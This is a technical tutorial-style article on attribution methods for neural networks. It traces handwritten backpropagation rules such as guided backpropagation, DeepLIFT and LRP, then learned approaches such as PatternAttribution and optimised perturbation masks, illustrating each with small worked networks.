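# Learning the backpropagation rules used for attribution by optimisation

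## How a backward pass assigns credit, and the rules written by hand up to 2017

An attribution method scores how much each input to a trained neural network contributed to one of its outputs. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, so the scores make a heatmap over the picture. In a text model the inputs are words or pieces of words. Internal parts of a network can be scored in the same way. Some methods find the scores by changing inputs and running the network again. Others run the network forwards once and then send a signal back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer, in a single backward pass. A *propagation rule* is the formula for computing the signal at a layer's inputs from the signal at its outputs.

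Until 2017, the designers of attribution methods wrote the backpropagation rules by hand. From 2017 on, some researchers left parts of a rule open and set them by optimising a stated objective. The result is a *learned rule*. Whether learning helps depends on what goes wrong with the handwritten rules, and most of these problems can be shown in a network with two inputs and two hidden units.

### Gradients, and gradient times input

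The simplest score is a derivative. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two investments whose total value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first supplied \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives the amount that input supplied, compared with a baseline of having invested nothing, while the derivative alone gives the effect of a small change from the current amounts.

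Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the use of derivatives to image classifiers. A class score is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, but near a given image it is approximately linear, with the partial derivatives at that image as the weights. Simonyan et al. scored each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative. Multiplying the signed derivative by the input instead gives *gradient times input*, $R_i = x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$.

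Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule. A unit $j$ in an ordinary layer takes a weighted sum of the values below it, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j$, and applies a nonlinearity $f$, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $f(z)=\max(0,z)$. The backward pass multiplies the signal by $w_{ij}$ at every connection and by $f'(z_j)$ at every nonlinearity. The product of these factors along one path from an input to the output, summed over all such paths, is the derivative. For a ReLU, $f'$ is 1 where the weighted sum was positive and 0 where it was negative, so a path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it had a positive sum, and zero if any had a negative one.

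Here is the small network:

$$h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2),\qquad y=h_2-h_1.$$

At $x=(2,1)$ the hidden units are $h_1=1$ and $h_2=3$, and $y=2$. The paths from $x_1$ through $h_2$ and $h_1$ have products $1$ and $-1$, which sum to a derivative of 0. The paths from $x_2$ through $h_2$ and $h_1$ have products $1$ and $(-1)(-1)=1$, which sum to a derivative of 2. Gradient times input is therefore $(0, 2)$.

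A zero for $x_1$ looks wrong because setting $x_1$ to 0 halves the output. For non-negative inputs, this network computes $y = x_2+\min(x_1,x_2)$. With $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the minimum is $x_2$, so small changes to $x_1$ don't affect the output, but reducing $x_1$ below 1 lowers it.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Researchers first departed from the plain gradient to picture what a unit inside the network responds to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept a single activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's filters in reverse down to the pixels. At each ReLU they rectified the backward signal. They reasoned that ReLU outputs are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this procedure, called deconvolution, matches backpropagation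 at convolutional and max-pooling layers and differs only at the ReLU.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, put the two conditions together and named the result guided backpropagation. With $s$ for the signal that arrives from above, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the three rules are:

| Rule at a ReLU | Signal passed down |
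|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $s\cdot\mathbf 1[z>0]$ |
| Deconvolution | $s\cdot\mathbf 1[s>0]$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $s\cdot\mathbf 1[z>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[s>0]$ |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to remove negative signals, which belong to neurons that lower the activation being studied. They acknowledged that the result is "an imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true gradient. Their evidence for the method was mostly visual. The images were sharper than those from deconvolution, especially in networks without max-pooling layers, where deconvolution failed on the higher layers.

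In the small network, the signal reaching $h_1$ is $-1$, and guided backpropagation discards it. The signal reaching $h_2$ is $+1$ and passes. Both inputs end up with a signal of 1, and multiplying by the inputs gives $(2,1)$. Deconvolution gives the same result here, since both weighted sums are positive. These would be good scores for the function $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$, but they leave out the subtraction of $h_1$, so they add up to 3, the value of $h_2$, while the network's output is 2.

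### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

An input can contribute to an output even when the output's derivative with respect to it is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises with $i_1+i_2$ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $i_1=i_2=1$, both derivatives are zero, and setting either input alone to zero leaves the output unchanged, even though the inputs together account for the whole output.

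Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input that the user chooses (for handwritten digits they chose an all-zero image, which matches the background). At a nonlinearity with a single input it replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences, the *multiplier*

$$m=\frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the value on the reference. Multipliers chain together across layers exactly as derivatives do. In the flat-topped example each input now gets half the credit. The multiplier also removes sudden jumps. For a single unit $\mathrm{relu}(x-10)$, gradient times input leaps from 0 to just over 10 as $x$ crosses 10, with a matching $-10$ on the bias term, while the DeepLIFT score rises smoothly from zero.

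This formula, the Rescale rule, does nothing for the small network. With a zero reference the multiplier at both ReLUs is 1, the same as the derivative, and the answer is again $(0,2)$. Shrikumar and colleagues knew of the problem and analysed a network that computes $\min(i_1,i_2)$, for which gradients, guided backpropagation and the Rescale rule all give the entire credit to one input. Their remedy, RevealCancel, splits the change in $z$ into a positive part $\Delta z^+$ and a negative part $\Delta z^-$ and averages the effect of adding each part first and adding it second:

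$$\Delta h^+=\tfrac12\big[f(\bar z+\Delta z^+)-f(\bar z)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(\bar z+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-f(\bar z+\Delta z^-)\big],$$

and likewise for $\Delta h^-$ with the signs exchanged. At $h_1$ the positive part is 2, from $x_1$, and the negative part is $-1$, from $x_2$. The formula credits them with $1.5$ and $-0.5$, and carrying this through to $y$ gives $(0.5, 1.5)$. For this network that is also the Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

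Integrated gradients handles saturation differently. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $\bar x$ to the input:

$$R_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)}\,d\alpha .$$

On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ the first input is always larger, so the gradient is constant and the answer is again $(0,2)$. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule usually approximates integrated gradients well and is faster to compute. The exception is networks that multiply activations together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do.

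### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines attribution scores without using derivatives. It treats the output's value as "relevance", and each unit passes its share down to the units that feed into it. Here $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ in the fraction of $R_j$ that goes to $i$; each unit then adds up what it receives from all the units above. The table leaves out biases, and its last column gives the scores for the small network.

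| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ that goes to $i$ | Scores at $x=(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $z_{ij}\big/\sum_{k}z_{kj}$ | $(0,\ 2)$ |
| LRP-epsilon | $z_{ij}\big/\big(\sum_{k}z_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_{k}z_{kj})\big)$ | $(0.33,\ 0.83)$ with $\varepsilon=1$ |
| LRP-gamma | $x_i(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)\big/\sum_{k}x_{k}(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)$ | $(1.07,\ 0.93)$ with $\gamma=1$ |
| LRP-alpha-beta | $\alpha\,z_{ij}^+\big/\sum_{k}z_{kj}^+ \;+\; \beta\,z_{ij}^-\big/\sum_{k}z_{kj}^-$, with $\alpha+\beta=1$ | $(1.33,\ 0.67)$ with $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0$ |

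LRP-0 is unstable because the denominator approaches zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which makes the relevances very large. The epsilon rule prevents this by enlarging the denominator, but it loses some relevance (0.83 of the original 2 in the table, which uses a deliberately large epsilon). The alpha-beta rule avoids both problems by handling positive and negative contributions separately. The later gamma rule favours positive weights by an adjustable amount.

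Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the positive-only rule. In the small network, $h_2$ contributes $+3$ to the output and $h_1$ contributes $-1$, so all of the relevance, 2, goes to $h_2$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 2 and 1 to $h_2$, they receive two thirds and one third of that relevance, or $(1.33, 0.67)$. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, note that Excitation Backprop, another method of the period, uses the same rule.

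Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-epsilon with a negligible epsilon is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with $f(z)/z$ in place of $f'(z)$ at every nonlinearity, followed by multiplication by the input. For a ReLU the two factors are equal, so LRP-0 and gradient times input agree on the small network and on any other network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. A sigmoid isn't zero at $z = 0$, so $f(z)/z$ can become enormous when $z$ is close to zero, and the attributions in their experiments stopped making sense. DeepLIFT fits the same scheme, with a ratio of differences in place of $f'(z)$. The gamma and alpha-beta rules don't, because they also change the weights used in the backward pass.

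In practice, people use different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=1$ to the fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and the alpha-beta rule to its convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred RevealCancel in every layer for handwritten digits. For DNA sequences they kept it only in the fully connected layer, because the Rescale rule gave less noise in the convolutional layers. LRP was later extended to attention layers, which needed their own rules.

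### Completeness and the deletion test

The small network therefore has several competing attributions. Four of them come from gradient times input, guided backpropagation times input, positive-only LRP, and setting each input to zero in turn, which lowers $y$ by 1 for $x_1$ and by 2 for $x_2$. Researchers mostly judge such attributions by two criteria.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value on a baseline: $\sum_i R_i = y(x)-y(\bar x)$. DeepLIFT papers call this property summation-to-delta, and LRP papers call its layer-by-layer form conservation. In the example, the scores must add up to 2.

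The *deletion test* removes inputs one at a time in order of their attributions, usually by replacing them with a baseline value, and records the output after each removal. A good ordering makes the output fall quickly when the most relevant inputs are removed first (MoRF) and keeps it high for as long as possible when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF).

| Procedure | Scores | Sum | Output after first MoRF deletion | Output after first LeRF deletion |
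|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $(0,\ 2)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | $(2,\ 1)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive-only LRP | $(1.33,\ 0.67)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeroing each input in turn | $(1,\ 2)$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient times input meets both criteria, completeness and correct ranking, and guided backpropagation meets neither. Positive-only LRP is complete but ranks the inputs in reverse order. Zeroing each input ranks them correctly, but its scores add up to too much.

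Gradient times input meets both criteria, but that doesn't make it the best rule, since it assigns nothing to an input whose removal halves the output. RevealCancel's $(0.5, 1.5)$ also meets both, as does $(-5, 7)$. Completeness constrains only the total and the deletion test depends only on the order, so many absurd answers satisfy both. Bach and colleagues made a similar point about their own conservation property, which on its own guarantees neither a unique decomposition nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides the prediction among the inputs according to the absolute size of each contribution. The total is right, but every input appears to support the prediction, including those that counted against it.

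Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires that for every set of $n$ inputs, the attributions in the set add up to the drop in output when all of them are removed together. With $n=1$, the attributions for the small network must be $(1,2)$. With $n=2$, the property is the same as completeness and the attributions must add up to 2, so no pair of numbers meets both requirements. They prove that the methods they studied satisfy the property for every $n$ only when the model behaves linearly. Intuitively, one number per input cannot capture how inputs interact.

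The same conflict appears in real networks. Ancona and colleagues ran the deletion test on integrated gradients and single-pixel removal, using a digit classifier with sigmoid units. Single-pixel removal produced the steeper change at first, but integrated gradients was ahead after about 20 pixels. Which method does better on a deletion test can therefore depend on how many pixels the test deletes.

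Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise a further difficulty in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. An image with pixels removed may resemble nothing the network saw in training, so the network's output on it may be an artefact. The paper also suggests comparing any ordering with a random one and with the best one that a brute-force search can find for the chosen measure. The ordering found by search can itself serve as an explanation, so it is already an attribution obtained by optimisation.

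### Where learning can enter

Bach and colleagues state that LRP is a set of constraints, not the solution of an objective with a distinct minimum. Many rules satisfy the constraints, and a designer picks one by taste, by eye or after a few trials. An optimiser could make the choice instead in four places.

The backward pass does not have to reuse the forward weights $w_{ij}$; it can use other weights learned from data. The multiplier at each nonlinearity can also be learned. This multiplier is $f'(z)$ for the gradient and a ratio of differences for DeepLIFT, but it can instead be a free parameter, and work from 2020 trained such parameters separately for each image.

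A more modest option is to keep an existing rule and search over its settings, which designers have long tuned by hand. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, let the backward signal through a ReLU only where activation times signal exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero reproduces guided backpropagation times input, apart from a final step that removes negative scores, and they raised the threshold to the 98th percentile for their visual comparisons. The small network illustrates the difficulty of such a search. As $\gamma$ grows from 0, the gamma rule's answer moves from $(0,2)$ towards $(1.33, 0.67)$, passing through $(0.5,1.5)$ when $\gamma$ is a little over 0.18. Every answer along the way sums to 2, so completeness can't be used to choose among them. The deletion test only separates values of $\gamma$ below about 0.78, where $x_2$ ranks first, from values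 above it.

The last option uses a *mask* instead of a special backward rule. The mask multiplies each input or internal part by a number between 0 and 1 during the forward pass, and an optimiser adjusts these numbers according to how the output changes.

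## 2017: backward weights estimated from data

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued that the forward weights are the wrong ones to use in the backward pass. They analysed deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP on a linear model, the simplest neural network, and found that none of these methods recovered the part of the input that the model detects. They argued that there is little reason to trust a method on a network with millions of parameters if it fails on a linear model. Their two replacements, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, keep the backward pass but change its weights using statistics of the training data.

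### Why the weights don't point along the signal

Suppose that every input is the sum of a signal, which a neuron should detect, and a *distractor*, which varies for unrelated reasons:

$$x = a_s\,y + a_d\,\varepsilon,\qquad a_s=(1,0),\quad a_d=(1,1).$$

Here $y$ is the strength of the signal and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the distractor. The first input contains both, and the second contains only the distractor. Subtracting the second from the first recovers $y$ exactly, so the right weights are $w=(1,-1)$.

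With a signal of 2 and a distractor of 3, the input is $(2,0)+(3,3)=(5,3)$ and the output is $5-3=2$. Gradient times input gives $(5,-3)$, which correctly describes the arithmetic and sums to 2. But a reader of these scores would take the second input as evidence against the signal, when it contains no information about the signal. Kindermans and colleagues wanted the attribution to be $(2,0)$.

Finding out which signal a neuron detects requires data as well as its weights, because the weights depend heavily on the distractor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general solution for a signal that reaches only the first input, with strength $a_1$, and a distractor that reaches both inputs, with strengths $d_1$ and $d_2$. The weights are $1/a_1$ and $-d_1/(a_1d_2)$, so doubling the distractor in the first input doubles the second weight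 even though the signal hasn't changed. Different signals can also share the same weights. For example, $(1,-1)$ suits signals along $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(5,4)$ equally well, since the first component minus the second is 1 in each case.

Statisticians call the second input a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction without being predictive itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. An attribution method may then report age as a cause for concern.

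The distinction between weights and signal comes from brain imaging, where *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) set it out. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, but an accurate decoder can give large weights to places that only help to cancel noise.

### Fitting the pattern

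Assume that the signal is proportional to the neuron's output, so that the estimated signal is $a\,y$ for some vector $a$, the *pattern*. Whatever remains, $x-a\,y$, should be distractor, and the distractor should be uncorrelated with the output. Setting the covariance to zero gives the pattern directly:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x-a\,y,\;y)=\mathrm{cov}(x,y)-a\,\mathrm{var}(y)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)} .$$

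Each component of $a$ is the slope from regressing one input on the output. In a real network, $y$ is the neuron's own weighted sum, so the fit needs no labels. In the toy model, the covariance with the output is $\mathrm{var}(y)$ for the first input and zero for the second, so the pattern is $(1,0)$ and the estimated signal for $(5,3)$ is $(2,0)$. An input of $(103,101)$ gives the same estimate, because only the distractor has grown.

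In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) rewrite the formula to show more clearly what the fit adds. Since $y=w^\top x$, the pattern equals $Cw/(w^\top C w)$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs. Learning the pattern therefore means multiplying the forward weights by $C$ and rescaling, with no gradient descent. They compare this to one step of power iteration, which turns a vector towards the direction in which the data vary most. A pattern may therefore reflect the dominant variation in the data as much as the particular neuron.

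PatternNet replaces each weight $w_i$ in the backward pass with $a_i$ and returns an estimate of the signal. PatternAttribution replaces it with the product $w_ia_i$ and returns contributions to the output. In the example, both give $(2,0)$. The results differ if the signal direction is $(2,1)$ and the weights stay at $(1,-1)$. For $y=2$, PatternNet gives $(4,2)$, the signal itself, while PatternAttribution gives $(4,-2)$, whose entries add up to the output.

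*Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) implements both methods by first fitting to training data, then running an ordinary gradient pass with the weights replaced. The products $w_ia_i$ always sum to 1, so each neuron passes down exactly the credit it received. Completeness can still fail across the whole network, because the fixed products send credit to units whether or not they were active, and a ReLU that was off blocks the credit it receives.

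PatternAttribution can also be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory behind several LRP rules. Deep Taylor decomposition distributes a neuron's relevance in proportion to $w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$, where $\tilde x$ is a reference point at which the neuron's output is zero. Setting $\tilde x=0$ gives LRP-0. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show how using the estimated distractor, $(3,3)$ in the example, as the reference point gives PatternAttribution. They add that deep Taylor decomposition can produce almost any explanation, depending on the reference point. Designers otherwise choose this point by hand, but PatternAttribution determines it from a pattern fitted by regression.

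### The quality criterion

To compare signal estimators, Kindermans and colleagues measure how much of a neuron's output survives in the part of the input that the estimator left out. For an estimator $S$,

$$\rho(S)=1-\max_v\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top(x-S(x))\big).$$

The vector $v$ is the best linear readout of the remainder. If that readout is uncorrelated with the output, $\rho$ is 1 and the remainder looks like pure distractor; if it reproduces the output perfectly, $\rho$ is 0 and the estimator has missed the signal. The toy model gives the following values when the signal has variance 1 and the distractor variance 4.

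| Estimator | Estimated signal at $(5,3)$ | Attribution | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entire input | $(5,3)$ | $(5,-3)$ | undefined, since nothing remains |
| Along the weights, $w\,y/(w^\top w)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 0.76 |
| Along the fitted pattern | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 1 |

The first row shows a gap in the criterion. An estimator that counts the whole input as signal leaves no remainder, so $\rho$ can't penalise it. The criterion is informative only for estimators that restrict the signal, for example to a single direction per neuron.

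Computing $\rho$ requires only a record of each neuron's inputs and outputs on ordinary images. It does not require deleting pixels, switching off units or looking at the final prediction. As a training target, $\rho$ is a *decomposition objective* applied to one neuron at a time, meaning that the parts of an explanation must reconstruct what the model computes. A *faithfulness objective* would instead compare the attributions with the change in output after an *ablation*, which removes or replaces part of the input or network.

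Because each pattern is fitted locally, a neuron in the third layer gets the same pattern however the later layers use its output, even if those layers are replaced with random ones. Good patterns at every neuron don't guarantee that chaining them through sixteen layers explains the prediction. Sixt and colleagues later found that PatternAttribution's heatmaps were largely unchanged after they randomised the later layers.

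### Two patterns for a ReLU unit

The inputs that activate a ReLU unit may differ from the rest in more than strength. Kindermans and colleagues therefore fit two patterns. Write $E_+$ for an average over the inputs with $y>0$, $E_-$ for an average over the others, and $\pi_+$ for the share of positive cases. The covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y)=\pi_+\big(E_+[xy]-E_+[x]E[y]\big)+(1-\pi_+)\big(E_-[xy]-E_-[x]E[y]\big).$$

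The single pattern only had to match the total. The two-part estimator matches each part separately, which for the positive cases gives

$$a_+=\frac{E_+[xy]-E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top\big(E_+[xy]-E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)},$$

and the formula for $a_-$ is the same with the negative cases. The estimated signal is $a_+y$ when $y$ is positive and $a_-y$ otherwise. Since inactive units pass nothing back, the backward pass uses $a_+$.

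Assuming that the two parts of the covariance match separately can give the wrong pattern when the distractor's mean is not zero. Suppose the toy signal takes the values $-2,-1,1,2$ equally often, and the distractor is independent of it with a mean of 1. The single pattern is still $(1,0)$, but the positive pattern is $(1.6,0.6)$, because the distractor's mean adds to one part of the covariance and subtracts from the other, and the two effects cancel only in the total. Sixt and colleagues' version of the formula subtracts the mean output over positive cases, $E_+[y]$, instead of the overall mean, $E[y]$, and gives $(1,0)$ again. The difference probably matters in practice, because inputs from an earlier ReLU are never negative, so a distractor with a mean of exactly zero would be unusual.

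### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, pretrained on ImageNet. They fitted the patterns on one half of the training set and the readout vectors $v$ on the other half, then measured $\rho$ on the 50,000 validation images. Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs. Measuring $\rho$ took longer, about a day per estimator, because every neuron needs its own $v$. Once the patterns are fitted, each explanation takes one backward pass.

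They plotted $\rho$ layer by layer for four estimators: random directions, the weight direction (which they label the gradient), the single linear pattern and the two-part pattern. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The weight direction removed some in the first layer, where the filters resemble the patterns, but did little better than random in the higher layers. Both fitted patterns did much better throughout. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part pattern did better in the fully connected layers.

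This is good evidence against assuming that a neuron's weights depict what it detects. It is weaker evidence for the fitted patterns, because their formula comes from setting the correlation that $\rho$ measures to zero. The results on held-out images show that the fit generalises, but not that it explains the network.

The second experiment was a deletion test on the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, summed the attributions in each patch, and replaced the patches with their mean colour, highest score first. They recorded the predicted probability of the original class over 100 steps, by which point about a sixth of the image had gone. From worst to best, the orderings were:

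1. random order,
2. the linear pattern,
3. the weight direction,
4. the entire input treated as signal, which amounts to gradient times input,
5. the two-part pattern, ahead by a large margin.

The linear pattern's result is awkward for the theory because the pattern beat the weight direction on $\rho$ across the network but ranked the patches less well. A better fit at each neuron did not give a better account of the prediction. The cause may be the fully connected layers, where the linear pattern did worse than the two-part pattern, or its use of inputs that leave a ReLU inactive, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The two-part pattern's success still supports the theory, because the pattern was fitted without using the deletion test.

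### When the distractor correlates with the signal

The derivation assumed that signal and distractor add together, that each neuron's signal lies along one direction (or one for each sign of the output), and that the distractor is uncorrelated with the output. The criterion is also linear, so a remainder that predicted the size of the output but not its sign could pass unnoticed. The assumption about correlation is the most fragile. If it fails, the same regression gives

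$$a=a_s+a_d\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)},$$

and part of the distractor enters the pattern. The table keeps the toy neuron's weights at $(1,-1)$, its input at $(5,3)$ and the variances at 1 and 4, and changes only how signal and distractor go together in the data.

| $\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,y)$ | Fitted pattern | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(2,\ 0)$ |
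| 0.5 | $(1.5,\ 0.5)$ | $(3,\ -1)$ |
| −0.5 | $(0.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| −1 | $(0,\ -1)$ | $(0,\ 2)$ |

Every row sums to 2 and has a perfect $\rho$ of 1, because the regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output for any data. In the last row, where the correlation between signal and distractor is only −0.5, all the credit goes to the input built from distractor alone, and neither completeness nor $\rho$ shows this.

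The last row can be defended. With that covariance, the first input no longer correlates with the signal, because its two parts cancel, but the second input does. Wilming and colleagues define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and the second input now meets that standard. They concede that real suppressors are seldom perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and that the correct score is then unclear. The question is even harder in a hidden layer, because the only target is the neuron's own output and nobody has said which part of the input is the distractor.

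In the clean case, their results favour the fitted patterns. They study a classification problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, linked by correlated noise, and derive the scores that various methods give for the best possible classifier. That classifier can put about twice as much weight on the suppressor as on the informative feature. The gradient, integrated gradients and standard Shapley-value methods all give the suppressor a nonzero score, while the pattern and PatternAttribution give it exactly zero. All the successful methods use the statistics of the training data.

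Pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test, also assigns importance to the suppressor in their analysis. The toy neuron shows why the two standards conflict. Setting the second input to zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so that input's effect is −3. Gradient times input gives this value, while PatternAttribution leaves it out. Kindermans and colleagues could reply that the data would produce $(5,0)$ only with a signal of 5, so the ablation has changed the signal as well as removing the distractor.

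PatternAttribution correctly locates the signal in the data, which is the useful answer for the surgeon, while gradient times input correctly describes the function that the model computes. If a clerk types the wrong age into the blood-pressure model, the prediction changes, and a reader could not predict that from an attribution that gives age a score of zero.

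## 2017 to 2021: masks trained on the model's output, and what their objective rewards

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, built their explanations entirely by running the network on changed inputs, which fitting a pattern never involves. They trained a mask to find the part of an image whose removal most affects the output, which is a faithfulness objective. They used ordinary gradients only to improve the mask over several hundred steps.

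### Deletion and preservation

A mask value $m_i$ of 1 keeps pixel $i$, and 0 removes it. Removal can mean replacing the pixel with a constant colour, with noise or with a blurred version of the image; Fong and Vedaldi mostly used blur. Write $x_m$ for the masked image and $f_c$ for the model's probability for class $c$. They define two objectives:

$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_m\ f_c(x_m)+\lambda\sum_i(1-m_i),\qquad\qquad \text{preservation:}\quad \min_m\ -f_c(x_m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

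The deletion objective favours the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, and the preservation objective favours the smallest region that is enough to sustain it. A penalty on the region's size, weighted by $\lambda$, stops the optimiser from removing everything under deletion or keeping everything under preservation.

The two objectives can give different answers even in the small network from the first section, which computes $y=x_2+\min(x_1,x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. At $x=(2,1)$, with zero as the replacement value and $\lambda=0.5$, the best masks are:

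| Objective | Best mask | Masked input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(2,\ 0)$ | 0 |
| Preservation | $(0.5,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 |

Deletion removes only $x_2$, because the output is zero without it. Preservation keeps all of $x_2$ and half of $x_1$, because the other half of $x_1$ adds nothing. Both answers are correct, but a reader who sees only the deletion mask would conclude that $x_1$ doesn't matter.

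The price matters too. Preservation gives the same mask for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 4/3, but above 4/3 the best mask hides everything.

### Masks that exploit unnatural inputs

An optimiser that can set every pixel freely will find strange images, and a network's output on such images can be almost anything. Fong and Vedaldi show two cases. In one, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup instead of removing the cup. In the other, the mask left the object, a pole, in place and cut sharp shapes into the sky. Both masks met the objective by lowering the class probability, but they exposed a weakness of the network and did not explain how it recognises a normal photograph.

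Two changes to the deletion objective make this harder:

$$\min_m\ \lambda_1\sum_i(1-m_i)+\lambda_2\sum_i\|\nabla m_i\|_\beta^\beta+\mathbb E_\tau\big[f_c(x_m^{\tau})\big].$$

The second term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. The last term averages the prediction over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image relative to the mask, so a pattern that works only when aligned to the exact pixel gains little. Fong and Vedaldi also trained the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values and then enlarged it, which rules out fine detail.

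They then checked whether the masks depended on how regions were removed. They blurred the trained masks further, turned them into on-off masks, and applied them to 5,000 images. The class probability dropped quickly whether they filled the removed regions with a constant, noise or blur, although training had used only blur. The masks also helped explain individual predictions. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon, and manually covering the spoon lowered the class probability more than covering the jar of sauce. Many of the training pictures for that class appear to contain spoons.

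Even with a smooth mask, preservation has another problem, because it rewards a high output even when the original output was lower. Take the neuron from the previous section that subtracts a distractor, $y=x_1-x_2$, with input $(5,3)$ and output 2. With a small $\lambda$, the preservation mask keeps $x_1$ and hides $x_2$, which raises the output to 5. PatternAttribution also gave all the credit to $x_1$, but because $x_2$ contains no signal, whereas the mask hides $x_2$ because it lowers the output.

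### Fixing the area

The regularised objective adds up a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give different masks with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fixed the area in advance and optimised only the output:

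$$m_a=\underset{m\in\mathcal M,\ \text{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\ f_c(x_m),\qquad a^*=\min\{a:\ f_c(x_{m_a})\ge f_0\}.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ contains only smooth masks, $f_c$ is now the class score before it is converted to a probability, and $f_0$ is a chosen level, such as the score on the full image. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest area at which the score reaches $f_0$, and they call the mask for that area an *extremal perturbation*.

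To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise their distance from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty still has a weight, but they make it as large as the numerics allow, so the weight has little influence on which mask is chosen. The result should in principle be the smallest mask that reaches its score, but gradient ascent may miss a smaller one.

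In one example, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. This is the same effect as in the subtracting neuron, and the mask is not a summary of everything that influenced the score. On 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, larger masks consistently scored at least as high as smaller ones below the optimal area. The masks also changed substantially as Fong and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones.

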